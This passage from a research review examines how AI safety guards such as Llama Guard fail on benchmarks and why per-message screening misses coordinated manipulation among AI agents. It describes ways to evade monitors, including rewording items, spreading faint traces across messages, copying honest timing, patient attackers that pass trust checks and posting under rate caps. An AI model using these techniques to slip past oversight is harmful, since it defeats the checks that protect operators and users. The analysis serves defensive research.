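In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three authors works for a company that sells guards. They report detection rates of 93% to 96% for the best systems, with low false positive rates. The best guards matched the best general models on content moderation, and guards as a class ran about five times as fast. But Waibl and colleagues deliberately used only prompts that are unambiguously harmful or harmless, so these figures are close to the upper limit of what the systems can achieve.

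Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a much harder test, *GUARDSET-X*. Two of them work at Virtue AI, an AI security company. The team collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models write texts that break each rule. A model then wrote a safe counterpart on the same topic for every unsafe text. The table gives recall for three of the 19 guards in some of the domains. The last two rows cover the European Union's AI Act and its data-protection law, the GDPR.

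| | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, messaging | 49.4% | 54.8% | 85.1% |
| Finance | 49.0% | 60.6% | 77.1% |
| Education | 19.0% | 23.1% | 65.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 69.8% | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| EU AI Act | 38.7% | 3.8% | 72.7% |
| GDPR | 24.5% | 3.4% | 90.2% |

Recall alone makes some of these guards look better than they are. Precision can be calculated from recall and F1, since F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. On the GDPR items, WildGuard's F1 of 66.4% and recall of 90.2% give a precision of about 53%. Half of the items are unsafe, so flagging at random would give a precision of 50%. WildGuard evidently flagged almost everything about personal data. On finance, the same calculation gives a precision above 98%, so its recall of 77.1% there does not come from indiscriminate flagging.

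The calculation also casts doubt on Kang and colleagues' inference that scale alone doesn't guarantee better moderation. They base it on the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 having a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version (0.485 against 0.423). They may be right, but the small model's precision and recall are both close to 50% in every domain, which is what coin tosses would produce. The large model has a lower F1 because it flags much less.

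### Misinformation and manipulation

The most direct evidence on whether guards stop openly misleading content comes from Kang and colleagues, who tested four Llama Guard versions against Instagram's rules. F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 for the first version to 0.692 for Llama Guard 4, a large improvement that still falls well short of stopping such content. F1 on platform abuse rose from 0.151 to only 0.440. Averaged over all the guards they tested, F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, a tactic much closer to coordinated influence.

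Guards from other developers can do far worse on misinformation. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English and between 0% and 5% in seven other languages, with the lowest rate in Igbo. Llama Guard 3 8B did significantly better, while the first Llama Guard was about as weak as ShieldGemma. Plausible falsehoods often contain no alarming words. Waibl and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful claims in their test items were true, reasoning that a guard's job is to classify intent and content type, not to verify facts.

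There is less evidence on manipulation. NVIDIA's guards have a category called "Manipulation" and others for deception and political misinformation, but Artificial Analysis scored only the overall verdict of safe or unsafe, on three datasets built for other purposes. The EU AI Act items from Kang and colleagues include deception and subliminal manipulation among many other practices. Llama Guard 4's recall of 3.8% on those items is discouraging, though it isn't a score for manipulation alone.

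No published benchmark appears to test guards on plausible persuasive messages, as their targets would receive them, and record whether the messages changed anyone's mind. The benchmark from Waibl and colleagues comes closest, since "Harmful Manipulation" is one of its eleven categories, with 100 prompts. However, its headline rates pool all the categories. A system that detected 95% of the 1,100 harmful prompts would miss 55, and if all 55 concerned manipulation, it would catch only 45 of the 100 prompts in that category. The prompts are also requests for a chatbot to do something harmful, whereas the target of an influence campaign receives the finished message.

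### Harms outside the policy, and norms that depend on context

If a classifier's policy has no category for some harm, its score can drop close to chance. In the 2023 tests, OpenAI's service was otherwise capable but had no category for guns or drugs. It scored 0.035 on gun-related prompts and 0.085 on drug-related prompts, where random scores would have given about 0.02 and 0.07. Llama Guard, which had both categories, scored 0.798 on guns and 0.944 on drugs.

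Adding a category to a guard's list isn't always enough. Llama Guard 4's list includes privacy, but whether a disclosure is wrong often depends on who is asking. An AI agent may be allowed to give a client's policy details to an insurance agent but not a diagnosis meant for the client's doctor. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, tested Llama Guard 4 in such an insurance scenario and told it which disclosures were appropriate. On single prompts, it caught every attack but also flagged 75.69% of the legitimate requests.

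The result was worse in 20-turn conversations, where the attacker worked toward the secret gradually. Llama Guard 4 missed 65% of the attacks and flagged 100% of the harmless conversations. Reversing every verdict would have been more accurate, which is odd enough to call for a replication. Das and Fioretto were comparing the guard with their own filter, which reads the main model's internal activity. They also report that Llama Guard 4 used 1.93 gigabytes of memory, but its 12 billion parameters would take up about 6 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so their set-up may have been unusual.

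Longer conversations can also help a guard. Kang and colleagues found that 12 of 14 guards scored higher on conversations about code than on single requests about it, and 13 of 14 did so for cybersecurity. Their conversations gradually reveal what the user wants, so later turns supply evidence that a single request lacks. The attackers in the insurance scenario, however, had good reason to make each turn look harmless.

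### Text unlike the training data

Guards are trained on fluent text, and their labels for other text can be meaningless. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) altered a chat model's internals to stop it refusing harmful requests. On about half of the prompts, the altered model repeated the same few words over and over. They ran two common classifiers on 120 of these broken outputs. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled 98.3% of them harmful, while the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, labelled 1.7% harmful. The two classifiers agreed on 120 fluent outputs from the same model.

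A string of repeated words can't help anyone commit a crime, so the HarmBench classifier was surely closer to the truth. Llama Guard may have reacted to the harmful request that came before the broken answer, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The error would have changed a research finding. With Llama Guard as the judge, one method of altering the model seemed to produce 46 percentage points more harmful answers than another, but the difference disappeared once Dang and Ngo counted broken outputs as failures.

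A network of agents produces a lot of text that isn't ordinary prose, such as logs, tables, code fragments and truncated messages. A guard's accuracy on chat may not carry over to this material, so developers would need to test the guard on samples from their own system.

### Deliberate rewording

Ordinary benchmark items come from people who aren't trying to get past the guard under test. Kang and colleagues also altered their unsafe items and refined the new versions to get past guards. They tested five of the strongest guards, using only items that all five had flagged in the original form, so any altered item that got past a guard turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Granite Guardian is IBM's guard, MD-Judge comes from the research group OpenSafetyLab, and LLM Guard here runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

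| | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% |

Accuracy on the original items did not predict these rates well. Granite Guardian 5B was the easiest of the five guards to get past, although it had some of the highest F1 scores on the unaltered test, including the best of all 19 guards in both human-resources subsets. The five did not include any version of Llama Guard.

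A chat model refuses many harmful requests by itself, so a guard adds protection only on the ones the model would have answered. Even without a deliberate attack, the guard may perform worst on those requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught about 5% of 105 harmful requests that the chat model had answered, compared with an average recall of 30% on 24 other benchmarks. If the guard and the chat model tend to miss the same requests, the guard's overall recall overstates the protection it adds.

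Further training closed most of this gap. A version trained on additional harmful requests caught 99% of the 105, but it flagged 38% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding harmless examples to the training cut that rate to 1.3%, and the guard still caught about 90% of the harmful requests. However, it now flagged 30% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from under 2% before any further training. Training on another set of examples, with a technique to keep the guard's verdicts close to its earlier ones, reduced this to 13%. The weakness therefore came from missing training data, and developers can fix it if they accept more false alarms.

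### Groups of messages

Accuracy on a benchmark is the share of verdicts that are correct. Recall, precision and F1 also depend only on how many items received each combination of verdict and label. These scores would stay the same if a tester shuffled the items, changed who sent them, or delivered them all within one second.

The scores are good evidence of how well guards classify single items. When the text is fluent, the cases are clear and the policy is close to the one used for labeling, the best guards catch around nine in ten harmful items, with false positive rates from a few percent to about 15%. But benchmarks of this design can't measure whether a guard would detect a group of coordinated messages, because neither the items nor the labels contain information about groups. Artificial Analysis wants future tests to cover multi-turn conversations and tool use. That would make each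 item longer, but the twenty messages about Supplier B would still be separate items.

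## Theory of why message-by-message screening misses coordination

A coordinated campaign can get past a guard that reads one message at a time if each message contains only a trace of the campaign that is too faint to act on, or no trace at all. Adding up the guard's scores across messages helps with faint traces, but when there is no trace, detecting the campaign requires different data.

### Faint evidence in every message

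Suppose coordinated messages differ slightly from ordinary ones, perhaps because the person behind them favors certain phrases. The odds of a campaign are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. We can add up independent pieces of evidence if we use the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds.

A message that adds 0.2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.2, or about 1.22. An operator who started at odds of 1 to 1,000 would move to 1.22 to 1,000, and nobody would block a message on that basis. Thirty independent messages of this kind add 6 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^6, or about 400. The odds are then about 400 to 1,000, a probability of 29%, which is high enough for a person to take a look.

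Real messages vary, so some coordinated ones will look normal and some ordinary ones will look suspicious. Suppose a detector's scores for ordinary messages follow a bell curve, and its scores for coordinated messages follow the same curve shifted up by 0.63 standard deviations. On average, a coordinated message adds 0.2 to the log-odds of coordination and an ordinary one subtracts 0.2. A threshold that flags 2% of ordinary messages flags only about 8% of coordinated ones. The table applies three rules to groups of thirty messages from this invented example.

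| Rule for a group of thirty | Campaigns caught | Honest groups flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one message flagged | 91% | 45% |
| At least three messages flagged | 41% | 2% |
| Sum of the thirty scores above a threshold | 92% | 2% |

The first rule raises far too many false alarms, because an honest group has thirty chances to trigger one. The second needs a record of earlier labels and the third a record of earlier scores, so a guard that keeps nothing between calls can't apply either, even though it processed the evidence.

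The sum works this well only if the messages are independent. If thirty messages from one template share the same odd phrase, that phrase should count roughly once. The scores must also respond to coordination, and Llama Guard's don't, so adding up twenty near-zero scores for polite recommendations would probably not reveal it.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested the gain from pooling evidence, though on cyberattacks split across many conversations rather than on influence campaigns. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, a monitor that pooled evidence caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. The improvement is much smaller than in the bell-curve example, probably because single conversations in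 this test already contained strong evidence.

The operator also has to decide which messages to pool. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes defenses that keep a record of each user's past requests and responses under a stable account. In the supplier case, each sender's record would contain one message, while each recipient's record would contain all twenty.

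### No evidence in any single message

Suppose ten honest advisers and ten campaigners each write one message for Supplier B, using one of the same ten arguments, such as its prices or its support line. The advisers each pick an argument independently at random, while the campaigners randomly divide the arguments among themselves so that nobody repeats anyone else. In both groups, a given message has a one in ten chance of containing a given argument, so a guard that reads only one message can't tell the groups apart, however well its developers trained it. But the advisers would cover all ten arguments only about once in 2,800 attempts, while the campaigners do it every time. Ten messages with no repeated argument are therefore strong evidence of coordination.

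If individual coordinated messages have the same distribution as individual ordinary ones, any classifier that scores each message alone will flag both at exactly the same rate. A guard that flags 2% of ordinary messages will also flag 2% of coordinated ones, so its recall equals its false positive rate.

By the same reasoning, no detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by more than the total variation distance between the two kinds of input. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between the probability that one kind falls in the set and the probability that the other does. In the bell-curve example, it is 0.25 for one message and 0.92 for thirty. In the ten-argument example, it is zero for one message, and training the detector can't raise it.

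Timing works in the same way. If twenty campaigners agree on a random minute of the day, each message arrives at a random minute, as an honest one might. The burst appears only when someone compares the arrival times, so a guard that handles messages separately would miss it even if every message came with a time stamp. A shared target is also a property of the group. A campaigner could redirect genuine recommendations that would have gone to a hundred different agents, sending them all to the one that makes the decision.

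Few real campaigns fit this case perfectly. If a campaign sends only messages in favor of Supplier B, and honest advisers recommend it one time in three, a single recommendation triples the odds of a campaign. Twenty recommendations would multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion if honest opinions were independent. But if Supplier B really is the best choice, all twenty honest advisers may recommend it. A detector therefore needs features that the product's quality wouldn't explain, such as twenty messages in one minute.

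He and colleagues suggest looking for such features in the timing of posts, the network of contacts, and changes in the group's opinion, which may be faster or larger than expected. Researchers already use timing and network signals to find coordinated accounts on social media.

### How harmless messages move a group

Missing a campaign would matter little if harmless messages had no effect. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people influence each other, shows how small influences accumulate. Each agent repeatedly mixes its neighbors' opinions with its own starting view. In the form used by *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* (2024), with the weights already scaled to sum to 1, agent i's next opinion is

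x_i(t+1) = (1 − θ_i) · Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t) + θ_i · x_i(0)

Here x_i(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the share of its attention given to neighbor j. The stubbornness θ_i is the weight the agent keeps on its starting opinion, so an agent with θ_i = 1 never changes its mind.

Take ten agents that are choosing between suppliers, where 0 means keeping Supplier A and 1 means switching to Supplier B. Eight of them start at 0 with a stubbornness of 0.2, so each puts a weight of 0.8 on the equal average of the other nine. The remaining two are fixed at 1. After one round, each of the eight has moved to 0.8 × 2/9, or about 0.18. In the next round they also hear each other at 0.18, and they reach 0.29. Their opinions stop moving when the formula returns the number x that went in:

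x = 0.8 × (7x + 2) / 9, so x = 1.6 / 3.4 ≈ 0.47

The average of all ten agents is then 0.58. If the group picks whichever option is closer to its average, it switches to Supplier B.

Now halve the weight that the eight give to the two. Seven neighbors count in full and two count half, for a total weight of 8:

x = 0.8 × (7x + 1) / 8, so x = 0.8 / 2.4 ≈ 0.33

The average of all ten falls to 0.47, and the group keeps Supplier A.

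The formula has no term for whether a message is true, polite or safe. A guard can change the outcome only by removing messages, and these messages don't violate its policy. A structural filter can change the weights without analyzing the messages' content.

*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states the same model for the whole group at once. If influence can travel from any agent to any other and at least one agent is somewhat stubborn, opinions settle, and each final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions. In the first version of the example, the two fixed agents make up a fifth of the group but have 47% of the weight in every other agent's final opinion.

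The result depends heavily on the honest agents' stubbornness. If it were 0, the equation would become x = (7x + 2)/9, whose only solution is 1, so the eight would adopt the other two agents' view completely. Halving the weights would only delay this. The result also depends on position in the network. If the eight listened only to a single fixed agent at the center, they would settle at 0.8, well above the 0.47 that two fixed agents produce when everyone hears everyone.

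### The model checked against language models

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a formula for human discussion also describes language models, using groups of four to eight agents built on six language models. The agents answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool suits a task. In each of ten rounds, they exchanged reasons and reported a probability for every option. One agent had instructions to keep defending a randomly chosen wrong answer.

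Abedini and colleagues fitted a version of the formula with an extra weight for the agent's current opinion to the probabilities the agents had reported. The agents did not use the formula themselves. It accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the question set. When they fitted it only to rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, it accounted for 77% to 97%. That is a good result for such a simple model, but the last rounds are the easiest to predict because opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds.

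The prediction about position also held. Abedini and colleagues counted an attack on an honest agent as successful if the agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. The average success rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the center of a star, 0.33 in a fully connected group, and 0.24 with the attacker at the edge of a star. They didn't test a safety classifier, but a confident wrong answer to a common-sense question doesn't fall under any of Llama Guard's categories.

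Their defense gives less weight to unreliable agents. The system's owner sets questions with known answers, scores each agent's first reply, and attaches a trust weight to the agent's messages. The other agents are instructed to follow the answer with the most trust behind it instead of the majority answer. In the "warm-up" version, the owner sets ten questions at the start, then freezes the weights. An agent that answers 80% of them correctly gets a weight of 0.8 squared, or 0.64. In the "updates" version, all agents start with equal weights, which the owner adjusts after a random fifth of the questions. The table gives attack success rates for the five models tested. The patient attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and lies afterward.

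| | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Updates | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Warm-up, patient attacker | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Warm-up and updates, patient attacker | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The warm-up version worked well against an attacker that lied from the start. Abedini and colleagues write that the attack success rate fell consistently across models, but with updates alone it rose for MiniMax M2.5, from 0.10 to 0.16. The patient attacker exploited the frozen weights and succeeded far more often than with no defense. Adding updates after the warm-up reversed much of this increase, though the success rate stayed above the undefended level for three of the five models.

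The defense also needs questions with known answers. An owner can check an agent's common sense with such questions, but often can't check advice about which supplier will be more reliable next year. An attacker could answer every test question honestly and lie only about the supplier.

### Committed minorities and added agents

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied groups of twelve agents that handle security alerts. Each agent either escalates an alert for human review or dismisses it. The agents meet in random pairs and remember their last five encounters. After fifteen rounds with only honest agents, the researchers replaced some of them with agents that always dismiss alerts and give a fixed, expert-sounding reason.

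Honest agents dismissed a borderline alert with an average probability of about 0.53 when there were no attackers, and 0.61 to 0.69 when there were two to six. The attackers' share of the group mattered more than their number. When attackers committed to dismissal made up half the group, the honest agents' average was 0.69 in a group of 12, 0.68 in a group of 24 and 0.67 in a group of 48.

Magistrali and Shani could predict these shifts before any attack. They used the honest rounds to measure how often an agent dismissed for each number of partner dismissals it remembered, from zero to five. They then calculated the dismissal rate that would reproduce itself with a given number of attackers, as x does in the supplier example. For groups with two, four and five attackers, the forecasts were off by less than 0.01. Guessing 0.65 every time would have given an average error of 0.029, about five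 times their average error.

Tests of a single agent were much less informative. An isolated agent dismissed two alerts with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.34, but in an honest group these ended up at about 0.26 and 0.54. The gap grew from 0.043 to 0.28 and changed direction. Part of the change arises because the isolated figures average over two orders of the answer options and use a different sampling temperature. With the group's settings, the isolated gap is about 0.11, still well below 0.28.

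An explicit rule protected the group far better than judgment did. When the policy forbade dismissing an alert with a missing record, honest agents dismissed it with probability 0.011, and six attackers that argued for dismissal raised this to 0.049. Operators could therefore gain a lot by writing down their most important rules.

The attackers' words had an effect beyond their votes. On another borderline alert, three silent attackers raised dismissal by 0.07, and three that gave reasons raised it by 0.21. A defense that counts only actions would not detect this difference.

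All the groups in these experiments ran on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the prompt promised points for matching a partner's choice. The agents conformed because the prompt told them to, so the results show which way a conforming group can be pushed but give little evidence of how readily agents conform without being told to.

He and colleagues simulated larger online discussions. They gave 200 language-model agents the opinions of real Reddit users and added 80 agents that argued against the majority for 50 rounds. The figures are for the 200 original agents.

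| Topic and position of the added agents | Share with that position, without them | Share with them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 points |
| Capitalism, against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 points |
| Feminism, against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 points |
| Brexit, in favor | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 points |

The changes are in percentage points, although He and colleagues write them with a percent sign. Opposition to capitalism became more than 17 times as common, while opposition to feminism barely changed. They attribute the difference to the original consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. This explanation is doubtful because, in their own figures, without the added agents 89.4% favored capitalism and only 79.5% favored feminism.

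The added agents made up 29% of all participants, a larger share than most campaigns could manage. In separate runs on abortion, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but adding 40 did. Wide reach could make up for small numbers, though. In a group of 50, a single agent raised opposition from 10.4% to 23.4% when half the group saw its posts, and to 42.9% when everyone did. A compassionate tone also persuaded more agents than moral condemnation, which is a problem for guards because a kind message is less likely to break a content rule.

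The two studies differ on whether attackers' influence lasts after they leave. When Magistrali and Shani replaced six attackers with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, average dismissal returned to about 0.53 in both cases. In the study by He and colleagues, opposition stayed 1 point higher if the added agents left after round 10 and 5.5 points higher if they left after round 30. Agents in the first study remembered only their last five encounters, which probably helps explain the recovery, because encounters with honest agents soon replaced those with attackers.

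### Giving the guard the whole transcript

The argument so far applies only to a guard that reads one message at a time. A developer could instead put all twenty messages into one prompt, with their senders and arrival times, and ask whether they look coordinated. A capable model might detect that ten advisers never repeated a point, or that twenty messages came within a minute. It could also identify the same argument in different words, which a simple counter can't.

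This reply is correct in principle. The input sets the same upper limit on detection for a language model as for a counting rule. A guard with the full log has at least as much evidence as a rule that uses part of it, though the guard may not use that evidence well. The limit therefore comes from the unit the guard judges and the data it receives, rather than from the use of a classifier.

The developer still has to choose which messages go into the transcript. If the twenty campaigners write to twenty different agents, each agent's complete transcript contains only one message from the campaign, so the guard sees no more of the campaign than it would by screening each message separately. Testing every combination of messages is impractical, since even 100 messages can form more than 75 million different groups of five. Testing many groups would also turn up some that look coordinated by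 chance.

Even a complete transcript can't reveal a campaign whose traffic looks exactly like honest traffic. Suppose twenty campaigners copy the timing, wording and targets of twenty honest advisers. The total variation distance between the campaign's complete log and the honest one is then zero, so neither a guard nor a structural filter can find the campaign from traffic alone. The operator needs information from outside the traffic, such as who owns the accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers harmful tasks split among accounts that a provider can't connect, and similarly concludes that if attackers can retry, a defense can't be both robust and lenient toward ordinary users without an independent signal, such as a reliable link between accounts.

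### The matching limit of structural rules

Structural rules ignore the text, so they can't distinguish groups that differ only in what they write. Timing rules also flag honest bursts of messages, such as twenty reports of the same power failure. If honest bursts outnumber campaigns by fifty to one, a rule that flags every burst has a precision of about 2%.

Changing the weights has a similar drawback. The two agents fixed at 1 in the supplier example might be campaigners, or they might be the only two that know Supplier A is about to go bankrupt. Whether they are right or wrong, halving their weight would reduce their effect from 0.47 to 0.33, and raising the other agents' stubbornness to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.18. Abedini and colleagues recognize this trade-off. They base trust on agents' accuracy on questions with known answers, because accuracy gives the owner a reason to discount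 one agent and not another.

A sender can also stay under any cap by posting slowly. With a limit of five messages an hour, an agent that sends four an hour can send 672 in a week. But posting less often can weaken a campaign. In the simulation by He and colleagues, 80 agents that posted in every round clearly raised opposition, and those that posted every fourth round raised it less. When they posted every eighth round, opinions drifted back toward the level without a campaign. A cap can therefore reduce influence even if no sender ever exceeds it, unless the attacker adds accounts to compensate.

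Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, tested a wider range of structural changes. Their language-model agents wrote posts to each other on networks taken from Reddit and Twitter, while six manipulators tried to push opinions to the extremes. The researchers showed agents older posts from elsewhere in the network, added random contacts, made quiet agents more active, and had recipients ignore half of the posts from agents with extreme opinions. These changes reduced polarization, but it generally stayed higher than it was without manipulators. Making everyone more active had a notable effect because the manipulators no longer dominated the conversation.

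## A simulation that compares a structural filter with a LlamaGuard-style classifier

The claim that structural filters do better on burst timing rests on one comparison in *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, which de Curtò and colleagues published in May 2026. They simulated a planner that tries to persuade a group of agents to cooperate, and a structural filter that chooses among the planner's draft plans. Most of their experiments compare this filter with no filter. The comparison with a LlamaGuard-style baseline is a separate test that involved no agents or messages.

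### The planner, the pool and the agents

The simulation has 30 agents on a scale-free network, in which a few agents (hubs) have many connections and most have only a few. At each of 50 steps, every agent either cooperates or defects, and plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbor. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore always scores more in a single round, although everyone would score more if everyone cooperated than if everyone defected.

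Every five steps, a planner built on the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct receives a noisy summary of the group and writes an influence policy. The policy specifies the targets (such as hubs), a theme (moral, economic, identity or hybrid), an intensity between 0 and 1, burst or periodic timing, and the planner's stated confidence in the policy. The same model then critiques the policy under a different prompt, and the program lowers the intensity if the critique rejects the policy or rates its risk as high.

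The program turns this plan into a pool of candidates. Three are ordinary: the plan itself, a copy with the intensity raised by 0.10, and a copy with it lowered by 0.15. To imitate a planner that an attacker has partly taken over, the program can add three manipulative candidates, all with burst timing:

- a fear theme with misleading claims
- an identity theme with exaggerated claims
- a hybrid theme with factual claims

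The simulation adds each of three manipulative plans to the pool independently with probability 0.65, so a pool contains 1.95 of them on average. The filter then picks one plan from the pool.

A language model turns the chosen plan into a message of two or three sentences, which goes to six of the 30 agents. Each recipient is a language model with an assigned personality, such as skeptic or conformist. It outputs a number from −0.30 to +0.30 for how far the message shifts its willingness to cooperate. The program multiplies this shift by one minus the agent's resistance and adds the result to a base probability of cooperation, calculated from the game so far. An agent with a base probability of 0.45, a resistance of 0.30 and a shift of +0.20 would cooperate with probability 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.59. De Curtò and colleagues chose this indirect method because language models tend to cooperate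 too readily when they make the decision themselves.

### The filter's rules and the Ethical Cooperation Score

The filter first applies three hard rules. It rejects any plan with an intensity above 0.80, any plan with exaggerated or misleading claims, and any plan with a fear theme. Among the remaining plans, it picks the one with the highest value of

score = c(0.5 + ι) − 0.9R − 0.6ι − 0.5 max(0, β − 0.55)

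Here ι is the plan's intensity and c is apparently the planner's stated confidence. R is a manipulation risk that increases with fear framing, false claims, high intensity and burst timing. The paper doesn't define β, but β has no plan subscript, so it is presumably the same for every candidate and wouldn't change their order. The first term rewards plans that should have a strong effect, and the others subtract penalties.

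Two simpler selectors show how much each part contributes. One applies the same hard rules and then picks the most intense remaining plan. The other has no rules and maximizes the first term alone, which favors intensity.

The primary measure is the Ethical Cooperation Score (ECS):

ECS = C × A × I × F

C is the share of agents that cooperate. A (autonomy) is 1 − 0.35p − 0.15b, where p is the rate at which messages persuade agents and b is the rate at which they backfire. I (integrity) is 1 if the chosen plan's claims are factual, 0.2 if they are exaggerated and 0 if they are misleading. F (fairness) is 1 minus the difference in cooperation between hubs and agents at the edge of the network. In the first experiment, the filter averaged 0.300 for C, 0.728 for A, 1.000 for I and 0.823 for F. The product of these averages is 0.180, close to the reported ECS of 0.176, which is an average of the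 scores at each step.

None of the four factors includes timing, so a burst plan and a periodic plan get the same ECS if the agents react to them in the same way. The paper also doesn't describe any step where the burst label changes when or how often an agent receives a message. Timing can therefore appear only as a secondary risk measure, which de Curtò and colleagues report as the share of selected plans with the burst label.

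### Results with agents

The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | ECS | Cooperation | Autonomy | Integrity | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural filter | 0.163 (0.150–0.174) | 0.275 (0.241–0.302) | 0.725 (0.690–0.761) | 1.000 | 0.825 (0.815–0.834) |
| Hard rules only | 0.167 (0.156–0.180) | 0.269 (0.237–0.295) | 0.758 (0.722–0.801) | 1.000 | 0.826 (0.807–0.841) |
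| No filter | 0.011 (0.000–0.028) | 0.257 (0.228–0.287) | 0.842 (0.821–0.862) | 0.071 (0.000–0.190) | 0.816 (0.779–0.853) |

The filter's large lead over no filter comes entirely from integrity. When de Curtò and colleagues left integrity out of the product, the unfiltered planner scored 0.012 higher. Integrity depends only on a plan's claims label, and the hard rules reject every label that would lower it. The filter was therefore certain to score 1.000 for integrity, and a selector that favors intensity was nearly certain to score close to 0 whenever the pool contained an intense, misleading plan. De Curtò and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their headline result a "near-deterministic scoring geometry".

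They repeated the comparison between the filter and no filter using five language models, three kinds of network and a group of 100 agents. The filter's lead in ECS stayed between about 0.14 and 0.25. None of these checks included the LlamaGuard-style baseline, so they provide no further evidence of how the filter compares with it.

Adding the scoring formula to the hard rules made no significant difference on any measure either. The full filter's ECS was 0.004 lower than that of the hard rules alone, well within the noise. De Curtò and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the hard rules.

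More surprisingly, the manipulative plans didn't work. Agents cooperated slightly less without the filter than with it, though the difference could easily be chance. The autonomy formula implies that messages in the first experiment persuaded agents about 64% of the time with the filter and 23% without it. Measured autonomy was therefore higher without the filter, since the formula penalizes persuasion more heavily than backlash.

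One possible cause is a label that the program puts before each message. Filtered messages begin with "Community-approved message", while unfiltered ones based on fear or misleading claims begin with "URGENT WARNING". The agents may have reacted to these words as much as to the message. In *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), agents in a similar 30-agent model cooperated 28.0% of the time with no messages, about as often as the agents here did under manipulation. There was therefore little successful influence to stop, so the experiment hardly tests a defence against it.

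### The comparison with the LlamaGuard-style baseline

To compare the structural filter with other defences, de Curtò and colleagues generated 2,000 synthetic pools and recorded which plan each method selected. The other defences included a LlamaGuard-style baseline and a critique-and-revise baseline modeled on Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticizes and rewrites its own output according to written principles.

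| | Integrity | Mean intensity | Composite manipulation risk | Misleading plans | Burst plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural filter | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard rules only | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.30 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Critique-and-revise baseline | 1.000 | 0.683 | 0.08 | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| LlamaGuard-style baseline | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.65 | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| No filter | 0.171 | 0.931 | 2.49 | 63.3% | 96.0% |

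The structural filter and the LlamaGuard-style baseline score the same on integrity, but differ by 65 percentage points on burst timing and 0.65 on composite risk. The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 2,000 pools, random variation in their make-up would move a share of 65% by about two points in either direction. That range doesn't include the much larger uncertainty about whether the baseline behaves like Llama Guard.

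De Curtò and colleagues describe both outside baselines as "deterministic rule-based proxies", which they chose to keep the randomness of language models out of the comparison. The LlamaGuard-style baseline doesn't use Meta's weights or prompt any other model. It calculates a manipulation risk from each plan's fields, discards every plan with a risk of 1.0 or more, and takes the remaining plan with the highest expected effect. The critique-and-revise baseline starts with the plan that has the highest expected effect. If its risk is 1.0 or more, the program multiplies the intensity by 0.7, replaces forbidden themes and claims, and removes burst timing. It repeats this up to three times.

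A defence that bases its decisions on declared fields is a structural filter, so the study in effect compares structural filters with different rules. The real Llama Guard receives a policy, a role and a conversation, with no field for intensity or timing. The study's baseline received the timing, and its risk score included a penalty for bursts. It still selected burst plans because the penalty was too small to raise their scores to the cutoff.

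The figures on misleading content have the same limitation. The baseline let no misleading plan through because its risk score penalizes the label "misleading". Llama Guard would have to recognize a misleading message from its text, which is much harder, as its misinformation scores in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues showed. The simulation therefore does not directly support either half of the claim for real guards.

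### The factual plan with burst timing

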